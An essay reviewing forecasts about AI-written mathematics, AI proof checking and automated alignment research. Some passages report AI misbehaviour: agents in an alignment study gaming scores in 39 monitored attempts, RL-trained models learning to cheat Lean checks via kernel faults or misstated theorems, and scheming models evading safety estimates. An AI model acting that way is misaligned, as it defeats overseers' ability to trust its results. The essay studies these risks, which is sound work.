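In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet that AI would not be writing first-rate mathematics papers on its own by 2030. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, took the other side. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, sets out the terms, under which Litt decides who wins. The paper must be in number theory and as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. The system may spend up to $100,000 on inference compute for each paper, and nobody may give it detailed mathematical guidance.

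Litt gave odds of 3 to 1, which make sense only for someone who puts the chance of losing below 25%. About a year later, Litt expected to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes the explanation, in which Litt admits misjudging even the models that already existed. Litt still wasn't sure that AI could invent an important new concept or ask the right question, but saw no part of mathematical research that AI couldn't do in principle.

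The bet isn't due until March 2030, so Litt's change of mind doesn't settle it. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the computing for each result in OpenAI's October release cost a tiny fraction of the allowance. Writing quality could be a bigger obstacle, since current models solve problems better than they explain them. The standard is also uncertain. Litt describes it as the level of the best few papers of 2025, which is probably higher than that of a typical *Annals* paper. A person has to judge whether an AI paper meets it, and AI evaluators have been poor at judging merit.

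Besiroglu had lost an earlier bet. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet against rapid progress. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they bet at even odds that no more than one of several events would happen by January 1, 2026. The events included a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark and a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, two years before the deadline.

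### Forecasts that came too early

Other forecasters expected too much. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, judges this false "in the relevant sense", and AI Forecast Ledger also counts it as a miss. The qualification matters because Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure AI's share of it. AI could write a large share of the lines while people still do most of the work that makes them useful. For the same reason, nobody can say how many years off his prediction was.

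The review also covers two forecasts from 2024 about mathematics. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of 2025 Taelin's company would have an AI that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as Taelin could. Both were wrong, but McLau's date was only about a year too early for AI in general, while the AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 were about 28 years too late. McLau's forecast would therefore have been much more useful for planning for the arrival of machine-made mathematics.

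On AI Forecast Ledger, only one of the five forecasts that had come due by August 2026 was a hit, and the four misses all expected too much. But the site collects "the loudest public predictions", and a bold prediction with a close deadline is much more likely to get attention than a cautious one. The yearly review notes a similar bias in its own sample. (The site also has two AI models check its verdicts, so its scores depend partly on AI evaluators.)

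### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at a wider range of forecasters. In October the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts by group:

- Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public.
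- AI experts did better but were still too slow.
- Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. You would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18.

Todd also scored some personal forecasts, which were faster than most but still too slow in mathematics and programming:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
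| FrontierMath, very hard problems with known answers | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, contest programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

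Todd gives two reasons for the errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the new trend and a return to the old one. Todd had also misread low scores. When scores on a test grow at a steady proportional rate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that scores 4% may be much closer to a high score than it looks.

Todd also chose which forecasts to score, so they aren't a random sample. Most of the numerical forecasts were about benchmarks and revenue, and none was about how well AI checks other work. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Forecasters may therefore underestimate how soon AI will do well on tests but be much more accurate about how soon it changes the way people work. For evaluators, this would mean high scores early and a much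 slower decline in human checking.

### Szegedy's autoformalization

In 2020 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, made the best-known early prediction about checking mathematics by machine. *Towards Autoformalization of Mathematics and Code Correctness* (2023) quotes the claim that "successful autoformalization would represent a breakthrough for general AI." As Min and colleagues summarize the plan, one part of the system would propose formal versions of ordinary mathematics, and another would keep only those that a proof assistant could verify, then check that they meant the same as the original.

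This claim is about what would follow if autoformalization worked. It has no date, so we can't measure its error in years, but we can check how much of the plan exists. In February 2026, slides from the Topos Institute (2026) described formal verification as still needing extensive human work and listed automatic review of papers for correctness among the things that automatic formalization would make possible. Min and colleagues reported that the best method translated 71.4% of a set of geometry statements correctly, but only because people had already written the axioms, definitions and tools that the statements rely on. They knew of no method that attempted to write those foundations.

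That assessment was soon out of date. By the autumn Anthropic had a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines, which must include much supporting theory. The first half of Szegedy's plan, in which a proof assistant filters out invalid proofs, now works at very large scale. The last step is to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and this still depends on people or on AI judges that make mistakes.

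Szegedy also seems to have had the order wrong. He expected autoformalization to lead to general AI, but general models first learned to reason about mathematics mostly in ordinary language, and then became good enough to write formal proofs.

### Whether AI checks proofs better than the median mathematician

The clearest forecast about evaluators is in *Forward looking* (Chenyang An, early 2026). It predicts that by the end of 2026, the best AI systems will write research-level proofs better than the median professional mathematician, and will also verify proofs better. The forecast covers only informal proofs, so checking a Lean proof with a kernel doesn't count, although Chenyang An expects an AI verifier to translate some steps into Lean as one way of checking them.

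The first part of Chenyang An's forecast has come true. The test was whether AI would produce more correct proofs than a randomly chosen mathematician in a similar amount of time, on hard new problems in several areas. An ordinary mathematician doesn't settle hundreds of open problems in a few weeks, or even one famous problem in a career.

The case for the second part rests on several reasons, and the evidence from 2026 supports some better than others.

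A model that can write a long and original proof must already have some ability to check its own steps, but that ability may be much weaker than a good referee's. DeepSeek's generator, for example, graded its own proofs leniently.

An AI verifier can make many independent passes over a proof at low cost, but the twelve failed checks of the Manin proof suggest that these passes often miss the same mistakes.

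**AI can repeat the process until nothing is left to find.** A run of clean reports can be misleading, as it was with the repaired proof of Kamnitzer's conjecture.

The strongest reason is that human reviewers are scarce, slow and inconsistent. Even olympiad graders often disagree about a mark, and many referees don't check every proof in a paper. AI doesn't have to be very good to do better than a reviewer who has no time to read the paper.

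Chenyang An also listed signs that the forecast had failed, which few forecasters do:

| Sign of failure | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Impressive demonstrations that nobody can repeat | Little sign of this. Several systems got perfect scores at the 2026 IMO. |
| New results that fall apart under audit | Mostly not. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn 3 and repaired 14 of its 722 manuscripts. OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints it checked, but their main conclusions held. |
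| No surge of AI proofs, or a surge of mostly poor ones | The surge came. Most of the proofs seem to be correct, but mathematicians complain that they are badly written. |
| Verifiers that collapse on long or unfamiliar proofs | Partly. With a weak model, OSVerify rejected 70% of invalid contest proofs but only 58% of invalid proofs of research problems. |

None of these signs clearly counts against the forecast. But Chenyang An also set a stricter rule, that the prediction is wrong unless there is "robust evidence for both parts" by December. With less than four weeks left, there is no such evidence for the second part, on verification. The forecast as a whole is therefore on course to fail by its own rule, although this doesn't show that the second part is false. Chenyang An also expected human verification to become optional for much advanced work. That has not happened for important results,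 which experts still confirm.

Nobody has given the same research-level proofs to AI verifiers and to a random sample of professional mathematicians, then scored both against errors known in advance. Existing benchmarks can't replace this comparison, because their labels come from experts who took as long as they needed. A model can at best agree with those experts, and the benchmarks don't record how often an ordinary mathematician would disagree with them. For instance, GPT-5.5's error rates on VerifierBench sound poor, but we don't know what the median mathematician would score.

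The answer would also depend on which mathematician reads which proof. Mathematics is so specialized that a mathematician picked at random often couldn't follow a research proof from another field, let alone find a subtle gap in it. AI can probably already do better than that. GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the serious issues in the MathErrataBench preprints, and OSVerify found the Manin mistake after human readers had missed it. A specialist with a week to study a proof in their own field would be much harder to beat, and it is unclear whether AI would do better.

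A fair test would therefore fix the field and the time allowed, and compare how many flawed proofs AI and mathematicians reject when both wrongly reject the same share of valid proofs. It would also take a lot of work. If AI judged 80% of proofs correctly and mathematicians judged 70% correctly, researchers would need about 290 verdicts from each to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. At one day per proof, the human verdicts alone would take one mathematician more than a year of full-time work.

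## Forecasts still open and the trends they rest on

Two of the open forecasts are directly about evaluators. Chenyang An's comes due at the end of December, and a wager about Lean runs into 2027. Most of the others are about AI research as a whole, so readers have to infer what they imply for evaluators.

### A wager on a flawed Lean proof

In 2026 two specialists in formal methods, the use of mathematical proof to check software, bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-written Lean proof would get past experts for two days. One has a background in computer security and thinks it will happen. The other writes and reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative and thinks it won't. The loser pays a charity the winner chooses.

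The security specialist wins if all of this happens within a year of the announcement:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that gets attention on the Lean community's chat forum, for example because it claims a significant result.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it.
- The proof passes Comparator, the Lean FRO's tool for checking untrusted proofs.
- It takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because the formal statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a fault in Lean.

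The two announced the bet after the kernel faults of July 2026, so it runs until the second half of 2027.

The security specialist argues mainly from incentives. AI companies want to train models on tasks that a program can check, and theorem proving is about the best such task. Models trained by reinforcement learning keep learning to cheat, and there is no obvious reason why Lean would be an exception.

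The Lean programmer agrees with nearly all of this and expects more faults in Lean too, but disagrees about how long a fake proof would last. Experts can inspect a Lean proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past one check tends to look odd under another. They can also export a suspicious proof as plain data and study it without running any of its code. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture fits this view. Tracing the kernel fault behind it took three days, but anyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was cheating. But a model trained to get past reviewers would probably hide its tricks better.

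The Lean programmer worries about length, among other things, because a small trick is hard to find in a proof of many million lines. That may become less of a problem. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean's verified kernel, released in October, should also make faults harder to exploit.

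Neither development helps against a misstated theorem, which may be the security specialist's best chance of winning. The Lean programmer admits having thought less about that case. The closest example so far is the weakness in OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem, which the expert committee reported about a month after OpenAI presented the proof. That report wouldn't have settled the bet, because the committee worked in private.

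The bet's terms have two weaknesses. First, the security specialist wins only if someone discovers the flaw, so a fake that fooled everyone for the whole year would count as a win for the other side. Second, an honest mistranslation counts the same as deliberate cheating, although the bettors say a win for the security specialist would be a sign of serious misalignment. The kind of flaw will matter more than who wins to anyone who relies on Lean.

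### Superalignment by July 2027

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and put Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to do much more of that research.

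The plan relied heavily on evaluators. It called for AI assistants to help human judges, and for automated tools to search for bad behavior in models and for signs of it in their internal workings. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

This was a goal more than a forecast, and OpenAI said it might fail. But its test was fairly clear, because a solution had to include evidence that would convince machine-learning researchers. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had left. With about seven months to go, nobody has produced such evidence, and OpenAI will very probably miss the goal.

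Researchers have made more progress on the automated researcher itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that worked on ten known failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

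For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root. A method that scores 50%, 50% and 0% on three benchmarks gets 0% overall, while an ordinary average would give it 33%. This kept the agents from improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

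For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

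The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. Picking the best of so many attempts also means some of the winner's lead is luck. The result is better evidence that AI can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 the researchers were paid.

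The agents could search this way because people had already chosen benchmarks to judge the results. Even so, a monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count leaves out any cheating that the monitor missed.

One experiment came closer to the 2023 plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But superalignment also requires finding failures that nobody has measured yet. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

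### Work without a clear test of success

Progress on measurable problems will arguably help with the rest. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes mathematics, people can rely on experiments or proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, they mostly have to judge arguments by thinking about them, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

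Carlsmith thinks much alignment research is normal science, so people should be able to judge it well enough to automate it. Automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on evaluation. They could test whether AI assistance helps people find errors, study how models behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and develop ways to detect a model that is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. Better evaluation might make it safe to automate conceptual research too.

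Carlsmith gives no date and says only that there is "a real shot" at success. He also concedes that AI assistance may have limits. For example, it seems hard to help an average online worker judge new research in string theory. Carlsmith is therefore more cautious than Leike, who argues that research is generally easier to judge than to produce.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) explains how such a plan could go wrong even if no model is scheming. The paper concerns tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. An important example is estimating, from all the available research, how likely it is that the next AI system is safe to deploy.

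The paper gives several reasons why AI could make the errors in such an estimate harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. The systems produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, and those with similar training are likely to share mistakes, as the twelve failed checks of the Manin proof suggest.

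A mistake shared by several papers can ruin a safety estimate, even though a reviewer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong. Suppose the chance that a new system is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each find a result that is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000 to 1, so the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, with a 20% chance that it is false and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then about 10% (0.2 × 50%, plus a negligible amount), or 100 times higher.

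In most sciences, later experiments would expose a mistaken estimate. Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because the mistake could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Carlsmith also treats evaluation as an unsolved problem and Bowkis and colleagues cite Carlsmith's plan as one of their models. They differ on how much can be learned from tasks that people can check. Carlsmith expects studies of how AI models generalize to be very informative. Bowkis and colleagues reply that nobody can confirm an ability has carried over to a new task without some way to judge performance on that task.

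So far, Carlsmith has better evidence for the first half of the plan than for the second. The automated researchers show that AI can already do useful alignment work when the results are measurable, but no comparable result shows that this work makes conceptual research easier to judge. The best model in *TASTE* matched expert preferences between safety proposals only 60% of the time.

Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts problems that only an expert can judge, to measure how much AI assistance helps them. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a set of papers and another search for them with AI help. If people with AI assistance reliably found errors they would otherwise miss, including errors shared by several papers, Carlsmith's plan would look much more promising.

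The paper doesn't conclude that the problem is hopeless. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote it, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky in August 2026. In *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky suggests that current human institutions can't achieve superalignment, and Irving signals strong disagreement.

### Timelines for AI research

Other forecasters expect AI to take over research in general, including judging the work. Patel (2026), a podcaster, predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel had thought this was most of a decade away.

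Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem only two years after it could barely do school contests. It did so without showing much ability to ask deep questions or invent new theories. Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mostly want to improve a measurement, such as how efficiently a model trains. Persistent searching through well-defined problems is therefore more useful to AI companies than to mathematicians.

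If Patel is right about 2030, AI will also match the best referees by then, because refereeing is part of an expert's job. But Patel's argument is about work whose quality can be measured, so it gives little reason to expect good evaluators before 2030. For a time, AI could produce research as well as the best people do but be unable to tell reliably which results matter.

Two weeks later, Patel (2026) questioned Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computing power. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to expect this.

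| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | AI research is fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Rapid self-improvement makes AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Rapid self-improvement makes AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
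| Erdil | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |

Erdil's dates allow much more time to test evaluators before anyone has to depend on them. Expert-level evaluators in code or mathematics could still arrive long before 2040, since full automation requires AI to do everything else as well. Erdil has been too cautious before, and says in a conversation published by Epoch AI that some predictions from 2023 underestimated progress in mathematics. In an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil expected artificial general intelligence, AI about as capable as people in all areas, to take another three decades.

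None of these forecasts comes with a precise test. Testing a claim about "every field" would require a list of fields and a fair comparison with experts in each one. For 2027, Erdil also predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. These predictions will be easier to score, but success at video games would be weak evidence about AI evaluators because games have built-in scoring.

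*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* forecasts that by about 2029 to 2033, AI will plausibly need only a couple of hours to prove or disprove any statement that a mathematician could have settled in ten years. The essay predicts that developers will need reliable translation into formal language to get there, because a proof generator would learn to fool any less strict check. A commenter instead expects AI to become reliable enough at checking informal proofs, since mathematicians themselves improved mostly by checking proofs informally. A reliable checker of informal arguments might also work in fields that have no proof assistant.

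### Reading a trend: TasteVal

The steepest trend behind the short timelines comes from TasteVal, the benchmark of experiment design. Sherburn and a colleague gave models eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. The model under test proposed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The team recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

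The main measure is how efficiently a model uses experiments. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. Four more doublings would take a year and give

$$2.3 \times 2^4 \approx 37$$

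This figure depends heavily on the doubling time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, and before December 2025 the doubling time was 14 months:

| Doubling time | Efficiency after one more year, relative to the expert |
|---|---|
| 1.7 months | about 310 times |
| 3.0 months | 37 times |
| 5.0 months | 12 times |
| 14 months (the earlier pace) | 4 times |

The starting point is uncertain too, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The fast trend covers less than a year, a short period from which to predict another year.

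If the trend holds, a model that is 37 times as efficient would reach the expert's 40-hour score in about 65 minutes. The quality of the models' final results, measured against the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, a rate that would make it about 1.8 times as high in a year. This slower trend is also relevant to forecasting how good AI research will be.

Sherburn and a co-author put the fast trend into a model of AI progress, using parameters Kokotajlo chose. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that abilities TasteVal doesn't measure, including choosing which problems are worth solving, improve at the same rate.

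The trend is also weak evidence of how well models can judge finished work, because a program does most of the judging in TasteVal. It scores each submission, usually in under ten minutes, and the model uses the score, which a referee would not have, to plan its next experiment. When the team withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

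The models also did worse than the experts at telling real results from noise. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A referee who made the same mistake would accept findings that were only noise.

*rTaste* (2026), another test of research agents, concludes that they are currently better at examining a paper's claims than at proposing research that goes beyond it. This is encouraging for evaluators, but the agents examined the claims by running new experiments, so the finding may not apply to claims that no quick experiment can test.

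A side experiment in TasteVal is closer to what a referee does. Models read a description of an experiment and earlier results from the same project, then predicted the experiment's score without running it. The best models have closed about half the gap between guessing that the score will be the same as last time and making the most accurate prediction possible. At the current pace, they would close 90% of the gap by around October 2030.
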